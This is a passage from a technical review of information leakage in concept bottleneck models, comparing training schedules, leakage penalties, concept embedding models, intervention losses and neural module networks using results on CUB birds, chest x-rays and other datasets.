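The results on real chest x-rays were less clear. The CheXpert collection labels each image with findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and radiologists have outlined many of these findings on the images. When each image had its own labels, the maps for different findings highlighted different regions, and many fell inside the outlines. This was true of joint, independent and sequential training. When Furby and colleagues kept only images with one fixed combination of findings, the maps for all the findings looked alike.

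But even with image-level labels, the average share of positive relevance inside the outlines stayed below 40% for every finding. The fixed-combination models did better on some findings, including lung opacity, possibly because they used the same region of the lung for every finding and it happened to be the right one for opacity. They were also trained on far fewer images, at most about 45,000 compared with 223,000. The x-ray results therefore only weakly support the explanation from the card experiment. Image-level labels with varied combinations seem to make correct evidence much more likely, but they don't guarantee it.

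### Birds on the wrong background

Relying on the wrong evidence matters most when that evidence stops being available. Koh and colleagues tested this with TravelingBirds, a dataset they made by cutting each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grassy plains.

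| Training | Task error | Step error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.482 | 0.072 |
| Sequential | 0.496 | 0.072 |
| Joint | 0.482 | 0.069 |
| End-to-end | 0.627 | – |

All three concept models did much better than the end-to-end model. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so the training images show black wings against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate them with any one. The schedule made almost no difference, and joint training did not make the model depend more on the background than independent training did.

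The concept models still relied considerably on the background. Changing the backgrounds doesn't change the labels, so an independent second stage has the same training data here as it does with the ordinary CUB photographs. The independent model's error on those photographs was 0.240. The doubling of that error must come from the first stage, which got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per bird instead of about four. Koh and colleagues caution that the advantage over end-to-end training depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of change, and that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily provide it. If each concept belonged to a single species, it would be as closely tied to one background as the species itself.

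## Can joint training be constrained so that the steps carry only their own meaning?

Joint models leak because leaking lowers their total loss. A designer can remove that incentive by preventing the task loss from training the labelled values, or by letting it train them but making leaking raise the total loss overall. When the concept set is incomplete, either approach should lower accuracy if it works, because the leaked information was making up for the missing labels. A constrained model that loses no accuracy on an incomplete concept set is probably still leaking.

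### Hard concepts predicted one after another

Havasi and colleagues trained hard models independently, so the task loss never influences the concepts. At test time, these models sample yes-or-no values for the concepts. On the CUB bird dataset, they were less accurate than the best joint model, even though the concept set was complete. Havasi and colleagues attribute the gap to the first stage, which predicts each concept separately.

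Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, with equal probability. If the model draws the two values separately, a quarter of the draws have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither. These combinations are impossible, so they were absent from the second stage's training data. The second stage can learn what a pair of 0.5s means only if it is trained on soft predictions rather than true labels.

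The remedy is to predict the concepts in a fixed order and let each prediction depend on the earlier ones:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once a draw includes fur, the first stage can give scales a probability near zero, so the impossible combinations disappear. This raised accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7% on CUB, within about a point of the best joint model, and from 46.6% to 48.5% on the hospital records, slightly above the best joint model. Each pass over the hospital data took about six times as long.

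The share of test birds with all 112 concepts right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, almost exactly the share whose species the model got right. This suggests that the first stage often inferred a species early in the sequence and predicted the other attributes from it, which is possible because CUB's attributes are labeled by species.

When a model predicts concepts in sequence, correcting one concept can also change those that come earlier. The model fixes the corrected concept, draws values for the others, and weights each draw by the probability that the first stage would have given the corrected value. If a user changes "scales" to yes, draws that include fur lose almost all their weight.

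Rounding alone would not remove the incentive to leak. In the earlier example, a bird belongs to the species if it has at least two of three features, and the wing and beak have labels but the tail does not. If engineers train both stages jointly but round every value before passing it on, the first stage can still leak information about the tail. When a bird has one labelled feature and a striped tail, the first stage can mark both labelled features as present by moving the absent one's probability just past 0.5. The second stage can then classify every bird correctly by answering "yes" only when it receives two features.

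This code gives a quarter of the birds one wrong concept. It raises the step loss by 0.17 nats and lowers the task loss by 0.347 nats, so it reduces the total loss when λ is below about 2. A soft code could reduce the total loss at any λ if it was faint enough, but a rounded code has to push a value across 0.5 to change the output. Rounding therefore sets a minimum on how much a leak raises the step loss, and a high enough λ can make that increase outweigh the drop in task loss.

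For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a separate path of unlabelled yes-or-no values, z, and maximise

log p(c | x) + log E[ p(y | c, z) ], with z drawn from p(z | x)

The second term uses the true concepts, so the task loss trains z but sends no gradient through the concept predictions, although it can still affect them indirectly through shared layers. The task loss still rewards carrying extra information, but now in z, which has no labels for that information to contradict. In tests with only some of the concept groups labelled, this model matched the accuracy of a joint model. When the experimenters replaced z with a guess based on the concepts alone, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without the extra path.

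The same comparison gives a completeness score, I(Y; c) / I(Y; c, X), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the labelled concepts contain. Corrections still worked with the extra path in place, though less well on CUB when only one or two groups had labels.

### Penalising whatever the label does not explain

The step loss does not directly penalise a step's value for carrying information beyond its own concept. In their Minimal CBM, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty intended to reduce I(ĉⱼ; X | cⱼ), the information that step j carries about the input beyond its own label. This includes information about the answer, other concepts and anything else in the image.

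One can write this quantity as an average over the training examples:

I(ĉⱼ; X | cⱼ) = average of KL( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the distribution of the step's value for one image with the distribution across all images that share the label. If the step carries only its label, the two distributions are identical.

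The second distribution is hard to compute, so the method replaces it with a chosen target, q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ). The exact relation is

I(ĉⱼ; X | cⱼ) = average of KL( p(ĉⱼ | x) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ) − average of KL( p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) ‖ q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ) )

The average of the last term can't be negative, and it is subtracted, so the first term is an upper bound on the surplus information. Reducing the first term limits the surplus.

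The method then makes both distributions normal, with a variance of 1. The step's value is centred on the first stage's output, gⱼ(x), and the target is centred on t(cⱼ), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence reduces to ½ (gⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))². Leaving out the constant factor, the full objective is

L_Y + λ L_C + γ Σⱼ (gⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))²

The new term pulls every "present" value toward the same number, whatever else is in the image.

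With a variance of 1, training adds random noise to each value. This weakens faint codes, because a second stage that magnifies a tiny difference also magnifies the noise. Shifting a value up or down by a small amount d adds d²/2 nats to the divergence and, through this noise, can convey at most d²/2 nats about the answer. If the divergence has a weight of at least 1, no such code can lower the total loss. In principle, then, a strong enough penalty removes the incentive to leak, while a weaker one only reduces it.

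The experiments deliberately used incomplete sets of concepts. In MPI3D, a set of pictures that vary in seven known ways, the model had to name an object's shape. The labels left out the object's horizontal position, which the model needed for this task. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, 64 of 143 attributes had labels, and for CUB, 12 of 27 groups did. Leakage here is the share of the uncertainty about a left-out attribute that the steps remove beyond what the labels remove. All figures are percentages.

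| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Hard, in sequence | – | 24.2 | – | 68.9 | – | 75.5 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

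The table omits leakage for the hard model because Almudévar and colleagues measured it before the values were converted to yes or no, so we can infer little from that measurement about what the second stage received.

On MPI3D, the joint model's accuracy depended almost entirely on leakage. The strictest Minimal CBM and the hard model both scored between 24% and 25%, which is probably close to the best accuracy possible from the labels alone. Minimal CBM was trained on this dataset with γ set to 1, 3 and 5, and it still leaked at 1 and 3. According to the argument about noise, leaking should not help at those weights, so training may have stopped before reaching the minimum, or the code may scale the terms differently from the formula.

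A leak that matters can also remain when the leakage score is low. On Shapes3D (also called 3dshapes), the labels left out the floor and wall colours. At low γ, the leakage score fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy dropped to 32.2% only at medium γ. The score measures how well a classifier can recover the left-out colours, but the second stage needs only the object's shape, so the first stage can pass on the shape and drop most of the colour information.

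The penalty barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely on highly varied data. Uncertain labels may be part of the reason. If an image has probability p of being labelled "present", the output that minimises the penalty is 3(2p − 1). For the two species whose bellies annotators call red 90% and 60% of the time, the best outputs would be 2.4 and 0.6, so the penalty itself trains the first stage to pass on its uncertainty. There was a lot of uncertainty to pass on in CIFAR-10, where every model got about 15% of the concepts wrong.

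Information useless for the task was much easier to remove. On MPI3D, the joint model's steps reduced uncertainty about the object's vertical position by 7.4%, though that position had no bearing on the object's shape. The Minimal CBM brought this figure to zero at every γ, since the task loss did not counteract the penalty.

The fixed targets also suggest what value to use for each correction, since the second stage was trained on values clustered around 3 and −3. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts could increase a joint model's error. Minimal CBMs with low or medium γ responded best to corrections, especially partial ones.

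### Penalising information about the answer

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* turns one of the leakage scores described earlier into a training loss. For concept i, the penalty is

L_leak = ( [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y) )²

To use this in training, one needs an estimate of mutual information that changes smoothly with the predicted values. Sorting the values into bins would block the gradient. The method instead places a small bell curve on each value in a batch and adds the curves up to estimate how common each value is, both overall and within each class:

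Î(ĉᵢ; Y) = average of log [ p̂(ĉᵢ | y) / p̂(ĉᵢ) ]

If a concept's values are spread the same way in every class, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. Training adds this penalty to the usual two losses and raises its weight gradually from zero, so the model can start learning the concepts first.

In the main test, the model sorted news articles with photographs into sports, music, food and technology. Adding the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty does not target it. Separately, replacing the second stage's linear layer with one that passes each concept through a learned curve before adding the results reduced task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, which is consistent with the idea that an overly simple second stage encourages codes. But the new layer still adds up separate contributions,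 so it can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present" from honest yes-or-no values.

This penalty is narrower than the one in the Minimal CBM and leaves more room for a code. It applies to each concept separately, so it barely penalizes a signal that appears only when the second stage compares two values, though the task loss still rewards that signal. The earlier example of lighting and the "fur" and "tail" values is such a case.

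Squaring the difference creates another problem. The penalty is meant to preserve the information in the true labels, so it also rises when a prediction contains less information about the answer than its label does. The model can then lower the penalty by detecting the concept better, but also by adding information about the answer from anywhere else in the input.

Low scores after training on this penalty are weak evidence of honesty, because the evaluation uses the same measure that training reduced. On the news data, the complete method scored 0.005 with the smaller of two networks, compared with 0.027 for independent training. On 15 species from CUB with the larger network, the complete method scored worse than independent training (0.045 compared with 0.025) but was more accurate (85.3% compared with 72.3%).

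The intervention test is more informative because training did not optimise for it. On the news data, the complete method was the only one of four whose accuracy kept improving as the experimenters corrected more concepts. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. The "true" values in this test were similarity scores that other models computed for concepts proposed by a language model, not human judgements.

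### Training the concepts first, then everything together

Engineers can also leave the losses unchanged and alter the training procedure. In multi-head training, several second stages share one first stage, and another method replaces some predictions with true concepts during training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) change the schedule by training the first stage alone for half of the passes over the data, then training both stages together at a lower learning rate. They wanted to make concepts harder to manipulate with tiny changes to the image, and did not measure leakage.

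The table reports the share of wrong predictions for CUB and the root mean squared error for the knee x-rays, as in the first comparison of schedules.

| Training | Task error, CUB | Step error, CUB | Task error, x-rays | Step error, x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Concepts first, then joint | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

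On CUB, the combined schedule gained 60% of joint training's advantage in task accuracy and took on two thirds of its extra step error. This looks like joint training stopped partway, which fits the earlier argument about schedules that end with a joint phase. The learning rate on CUB fell only by half, and the concept weight was 0.001, so the step loss had little influence once the task loss was added.

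Sinha and colleagues also tried to erase concepts by changing images too slightly to see, while keeping the model's answer the same. On CUB, they succeeded for 66% of concepts in joint models, 56% in sequential models and 59% in models trained on the combined schedule. The differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, and a concept can be easy to erase without carrying hidden information.

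Ragkousis and Parbhoo provide more direct evidence, because they also trained a first stage on concepts alone before fine-tuning it jointly. They used Morpho-MNIST, which describes handwritten digits by shape attributes such as thickness and slant. Each attribute had only three levels, so the concepts left much of the digit's identity undetermined. When the first stage was frozen, a second stage trained on its soft predictions reached 52.3% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for a hard model of the same design.

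After 50 passes of joint fine-tuning, task accuracy depended strongly on the concept weight λ, reaching 56.1% at λ = 100, 95.0% at λ = 1 and 98.2% at λ = 0.1. Concept accuracy was 90.6%, 87.9% and 83.4% respectively, compared with 89.9% before fine-tuning, so better concepts can't explain the rise in task accuracy, except perhaps at λ = 100. Training on the concepts alone for 200 passes beforehand did not stop the model from learning to leak during joint fine-tuning. The incentive to leak remains under this schedule, and λ largely determines how much leakage occurs.

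### Confining leakage to the ends of a decision tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's own method accepts some leakage and tries to make it visible. It uses a decision tree as the second stage, which sorts examples by a series of questions about the concepts until each reaches an end point, called a leaf. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the first stage on the concept labels, and separately train a tree to predict the answer from the true yes-or-no labels.
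2. For each leaf, collect the training examples that reach it. Replace the labels of the concepts already used on the way there with the first stage's soft predictions, and keep the true labels of the rest.
3. Try to grow a smaller tree from that leaf, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf as before. If this succeeds, attach the smaller tree.

The first tree had already stopped splitting the group using hard labels. Any new split should therefore depend on the extra information in the soft values, and the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the answer is an estimate of the leakage:

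leakage ≈ H(y in the leaf) − weighted average of H(y in the two new groups)

In one CUB example, the available labels couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The added split tested whether the first stage was at least 70% confident that the bird had a solid breast pattern. Red-headed woodpeckers have plain white breasts, while red-bellied woodpeckers often have orange dots on theirs, so a reader can make sense of this leak.

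On a reduced set of only the digits 6, 8 and 9, the method extended 3 of the tree's 15 paths. The largest leak was 0.23 bits and raised accuracy on its path from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly fine-tuned first stage instead, the method extended 6 paths, with leaks of up to 0.97 bits, and accuracy on the path that had reached 57.7% was 80.7%.

The method does not reduce the incentive to leak. In the joint version, the first stage has already learned from the task loss by the time the tree is built, and the tree only limits where the second stage can use the soft values. The method also misses leakage through the rounded values that determine which path an example takes. This matters more when joint training has made the concepts less accurate, as it did at λ = 0.1.

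Confining leakage lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. With 45 of CUB's 112 concepts labelled and the same first stage for all three trees, the hard tree reached 46.5%, the tree with confined leakage reached 47.4%, and an ordinary tree that could use soft values at every split reached 55.6%. With the jointly fine-tuned first stage, the tree with confined leakage reached about 56%.

The estimates also depend on the size of the tree. Ragkousis and Parbhoo used hospital records to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive. When every leaf had to contain at least 150 patients, the method found a leak in the value for moderate kidney problems. When they lowered the minimum to 70, the tree could split the same patients using a true label for the condition of the heart and circulation, and the leak disappeared. At a minimum of 30, new leaks appeared that were hard to explain. One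 raised the predicted chance of survival when the first stage was over 90% confident that the patient's kidneys were in severe condition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take this as a sign of noisy labels.

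## Can leakage be harmless?

Preventing leakage lowers accuracy when labels are missing, as it did for the strictest Minimal CBM. Some designers therefore let unlabelled information through on purpose while trying to keep the benefits of labelled concepts. These include being able to improve an answer by correcting a wrong concept, and being able to see how the model reached the answer by reading the concepts. A model can offer the first benefit without the second, so each needs its own evidence.

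### Extra units and concept vectors

A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units alongside its labelled concepts and trains everything jointly. The free unit that Mahinpei and colleagues added in the majority task was a small example. These units give information another path to the answer, and training on the task loss can make them encode whatever helps predict it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed a design without a separate path. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a vector, for instance of 16 numbers. For each concept, the first stage computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". From this pair it computes the probability p that the concept is present, and it passes on the mixture

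v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The selected vector still depends on the image, so it keeps whatever else the first stage stored in it. If the concept were a single number, overwriting it with its true label would erase that extra information.

CEM training also uses random intervention, or RandInt, which gives each p a fixed chance, such as 25%, of being replaced by the true label, so the second stage learns from a mixture of predicted and corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that CEMs are at least about as accurate as ordinary networks, that corrections help them more than they help standard concept models, and that they still work when concept labels are scarce.

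### What the vectors contain

Parisini and colleagues argue that these vectors cannot be interpreted as concepts. The step loss applies only to p, but the second stage computes its answer from v. The two vectors can hold any amount of other information from the image, as long as they predict p well.

When plotted, the vectors that a concept embedding model (CEM) produced for a single concept clustered by the answer, and within those clusters by the values of other concepts, so they carried information beyond the concept itself. Across a range of CEMs, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors contained about the answer, but showed no such relation to concept accuracy. In an earlier experiment on the CUB bird dataset, removing up to 90% of the concepts left a CEM's accuracy essentially unchanged. That is hard to explain unless the second stage relies on unlabelled information,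 because a dozen attributes can't distinguish 200 species nearly as well as 112 can.

Raising the concept weight λ usually reduces leakage in a model with single-number concepts, but it did not help here. The probabilities p became cleaner, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. Part of that increase may only reflect correlations between the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues could not subtract a baseline computed from the true labels to correct for these correlations, because estimates of mutual information are biased differently for vectors and for single numbers.

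Random intervention may itself add a leak. When training corrects a concept, the second stage receives the vector that matches the truth. The first stage can therefore lower the loss by storing more information about the answer in the vector it predicts will match. A user who later corrects "red wing" to "yes" might then improve the answer because the "yes" vector contains more information about the species, whether or not red wings matter to the decision. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and on a version of the majority task, but not on two sets of generated pictures or on photographs of skin lesions.

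CEMs can thus respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. The full-correction test fails to detect their leakage because the correction doesn't remove it.

### What a leak-free model gives up

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replies that a model without leakage is often not worth having, because it can't use anything the labels leave out. In experiments on CUB, independent models lost the most accuracy as concepts were removed. Espinosa Zarlenga expects missing concepts to be normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every concept a future task will need. Using other AI models to generate concept sets automatically has not solved the problem, since models built on those sets still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

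The argument is sound up to a point, but it counts everything that travels through an added path as leakage. In a hybrid model, the "red wing" value could be honest while a separate unit carries information about the tail, the missing concept. Missing concepts therefore justify some route for unlabelled information, but not encoding it in a labelled value.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The definition splits each concept's representation into the part that a correction overwrites and a remainder. In a hybrid model, these are the concept value ĉᵢ and the unlabelled units z, so the conditions become

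sufficiency: I(Y; z | c) ≈ I(Y; X | c)

localisation: I(Y; ĉᵢ | z, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency requires z to contain everything the image reveals about the answer that the labels do not. Localisation requires each concept value to contribute as much information about the answer as its label does, given the others. If z contained a second copy of the wing colour, the wing value would contribute nothing new and the condition would fail.

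The majority example, in which the tail has no label, shows that localisation is only a rough guide. Suppose the model is ideal, so both concept values are accurate and z contains exactly the tail. The wing label supplies 0.216 nats about the answer given only the beak. The wing value supplies 0.347 nats given both the beak and the tail, because it decides the answer whenever those two disagree. The two sides of the condition therefore differ by more than a third of the larger one, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

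### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, z), y)

The full objective is the ordinary joint objective plus λ_int times this term. Computing the term takes only one more pass through the second stage, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%.

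The link to sufficiency takes two steps. For a given z, the lowest value that L_int can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the true concepts and z are known:

H(Y | c, z) = H(Y | c) − I(Y; z | c)

Training can't change the first term on the right, so minimising the loss means maximising the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that the second stage can represent the best possible predictor. It also assumes that a correction changes only the concept's own component, so the proof can't show that the loss produces localisation.

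Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that this happens because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and once training supplies the true wing colour in a fixed place, using it there is simpler than encoding it again in z. One supporting experiment used no step loss, but overwrote 22 units of an otherwise ordinary network with true concept labels when computing L_int. Correcting these units improved the answers, and the units' own values came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

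Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent training as the limit of this method as λ_int grows. The second stage then learns almost entirely from true labels, as in independent training. But the first stage is still trained on the ordinary task loss, whose gradient reaches it through the second stage. This resembles freezing the second stage and retraining the first, which leaves an incentive to leak. Fully independent training would also require dropping the ordinary task loss. With unlabelled units present, that would give nearly the objective Havasi and colleagues used for their added path, which also pairs true concepts with z.

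In one experiment, leakage persisted despite the added loss. The experiment used animal pictures with only 9 of 85 concepts labelled. Before any correction, jointly trained models with single-number concepts and no added path were more accurate than independently trained ones, but they lost accuracy as the experimenters corrected concepts.

Random intervention is a looser version of the same idea. It almost never corrects every concept at once (with 22 concepts, each corrected with a probability of 25%, the chance is about one in 18 trillion), so it mainly trains the second stage on partly corrected sets of concepts.

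### Twenty-two bird concepts

For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. The hybrid model had 500 unlabelled units alongside these concepts, and its second stage was linear. The table compares it with an independent model that had the same 22 concepts but no unlabelled units.

| | Hybrid with added loss | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
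| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid model was nearly 26 percentage points more accurate than the independent model and detected the concepts almost equally well. Corrections improved it too, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so it must have used information that the 22 labels lack.

Without the added loss, corrections did not improve a hybrid model of this size, CEMs trained without random intervention, or joint models that passed on raw scores. Adding the loss made all three correctable. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that random intervention had not achieved this for large hybrid models. With all 112 concepts labelled, corrections helped these models even without the added loss, though they barely helped CEMs trained without random intervention.

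This is good evidence that a leaking model can be correctable, but weaker evidence that the two conditions make it correctable, because the experiments varied the loss and did not directly measure whether the conditions are sufficient. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, since these depend on how the second stage uses its inputs.

### A correction that moves the error

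In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved by constructing an example that a correction can do arbitrarily great harm however closely the two conditions hold.

Let C be a labelled concept and U a missing one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The correct answer is

Y = C + bU

for some number b above 1. The first stage gets C wrong with a small probability p. The unlabelled unit z does not store U itself. It stores whether U differs from the predicted concept, with 1 for "differs" and 0 for "same". The second stage compares z with the predicted concept to recover U, then computes the answer.

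Before any correction, the second stage always recovers U correctly, and the answer is off by 1 only when the first stage got C wrong. Correcting C then changes one of the two values in the comparison but not z, so the second stage recovers the wrong U. The table follows one such case with b = 10, where C and U are both 1 and the correct answer is 11.

| | Concept value | z | Recovered U | Answer |
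|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After correction | 1 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average squared error rises from p to b²p, or from 0.01 to 1 when p = 0.01 and b = 10. Localisation holds exactly in this example, because z alone reveals nothing about C. Sufficiency holds only approximately, because z contains 92% of the information it should. Reducing p brings sufficiency arbitrarily close to exact, and increasing b can then make the harm arbitrarily large.

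The theorem shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the added loss fails. With one labelled concept, L_int is the error after the correction. That error becomes large here, so training on L_int would push the model to store U directly in z.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

The added loss covers only the state in which every concept is right, so it doesn't measure the model's state after a user checks three concepts out of fifty. Suppose the first stage misses a crow's black wings and black tail. Correcting only the wings gives the second stage a black-winged bird with a pale tail, a combination that may point to another species. Verghese and colleagues note that such mismatches can occur even with a complete set of concepts. When concepts are missing, the corrected values can also conflict with z, as in their proof.

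They therefore add a loss for single steps. If S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one, the monotonic loss is

L_mono = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected)

The penalty is zero when the next correction leaves the answer as good or improves it, and positive when the answer gets worse. Fifty concepts have too many subsets to try them all, so training samples a few steps for each batch, from the first correction to the last. The penalty's gradient changes the second stage and the unlabelled units but not the predicted concepts. Otherwise, the first stage could reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse, and concept error did rise in trials without this safeguard.

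On artificial data with five labelled concepts, Verghese and colleagues could test every subset and every order of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding L_int made the fully corrected answers better than the uncorrected ones, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding L_mono as well reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm from a full correction.

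For CUB, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 image-level attributes and trained three hybrid models on each set, with 32 unlabelled units. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either new loss, correcting all the concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198 nats on average, whereas with L_int it lowered the task loss by 0.0019 nats. The table shows the effect of adding L_mono.

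| | L_int alone | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful partial correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Worst partial harm, in nats | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Task accuracy | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The harm was smaller than the share of harmful orders suggests, because an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any point before the last correction. A rise of 0.0054 nats lowers the probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value, as a geometric average over the test birds. But averages can hide large losses on individual birds, and a user corrects one bird at a time. Verghese and colleagues also acknowledge that random orders differ from those of a person who checks the most suspicious concepts first.

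The new losses barely affected task accuracy, which was 77.94% without them. Concept error rose from 0.1410 to 0.1558 with L_int alone, and adding L_mono removed about two thirds of that increase. In these models, the concepts and the unlabelled units come from separate layers, and L_int overwrites the predicted concepts, so it can only affect those predictions indirectly. Perhaps it makes the second stage depend more on the concept values, so that the ordinary task loss has a stronger effect on them. That would be the usual mechanism of leakage in joint training.

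### Following the model's reasoning

None of the results on corrections show that a reader can tell from the concepts why the model gave its answer. The closest evidence comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, who compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the second stages of the hybrid and independent models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the hybrid model's second stage had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly more. A hybrid model trained without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

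The added loss therefore made the hybrid model rank its concepts much as an independent model does. This ranking doesn't measure how much of the answer comes from those concepts, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unlabelled units have no fixed range, so a small weight on a large value can have a large effect. The usual test for an added path, feeding it values unrelated to the image, would measure this more directly.

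The accuracy figures suggest that this would change many answers. In Verghese and colleagues' experiments, a classifier given the 50 true concepts still had 60% to 86% of its initial uncertainty about the species, depending on the set. Yet the hybrid models identified the right species for about 78% of the birds. Some of the difference may come from noisy labels, but much of it must come from information that no concept describes.

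Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics rarely say what they mean by "interpretable", and that claims without a measurable definition can't be tested. Parisini and colleagues do define it, calling a model interpretable if one can trace its output, deterministically and uniquely, to how active each meaningful concept is. A hybrid model that depends on its unlabelled units fails this definition by design, and so does a CEM whose vectors contain information beyond their concepts.

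Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users of a leaking model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but argues that the same holds for a leak-free model when concepts are missing. This seems to confuse the model's answer with the correct one. An independent model that uses hard concepts computes its answer from those concepts alone. Missing concepts often make its answers wrong, but a reader who has the concepts and the weights can still reproduce every one.

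A partial explanation may still be worth having, as Espinosa Zarlenga says, particularly when the alternative is a model that is wrong more than half the time. Its value depends on what it leaves out. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If the model encodes signs of spread anyway, a clinician could correct the grade and receive a better recommendation without learning that those signs had determined it.

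This hidden reliance matters more when conditions change, because the unlabelled signal may become unreliable without any named concept looking wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts such safety concerns as legitimate because neural networks in general learn unreliable shortcuts.

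## Do modular pipelines show the same pattern?

Larger systems also pass named results from one part to the next. A component called "find" might mark the dogs in a picture, and another called "count" might count them. The task loss can change the meaning of these results just as it changes the meaning of concepts, but engineers often have no labels for them. In that case λ is zero, and only the design of the components pushes "find" toward marking objects.

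| Pipeline | Intermediate step | Labels for the step | Main test of its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural module networks | The objects or words an operation picks out | None, or for some operations | Comparison with human annotations |
| Select-then-answer models | The chosen sentences or pixels | Usually none | A separately trained evaluator, or human readers |
| Perception with logical rules | Symbols, such as bits or digits | Usually none | Comparison with the true symbols |
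| Game-playing agents | Facts about the game, such as a teammate's position | Supplied by the game | Replacing estimates with true values |

### Modules called "find" and "count"

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs it with learned modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the modules did what their names suggest. In their image experiments, the network had to judge whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images. An object detector proposed boxes, and each module gave every box a probability. For the sentence "all the dogs are black", "find" should mark every dog, "filter" should keep the black ones, and the sentence is true if the two counts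 match. The researchers supplied the correct programs but trained the modules only on whether the sentence was true.

Experts then drew the correct boxes for each module in 536 examples. The table gives the modules' F1 score, which is high only if a module marks most of the correct boxes and few others. The best possible score was 0.89, because the detector's boxes did not always fit the objects.

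| How "count" works | Further measure | Answer accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses image features | None | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adds up the probabilities | None | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Adds them up, allowing for overlapping boxes | None | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same | Hide the rest of the sentence | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same | Pretrain with box labels | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same | Both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

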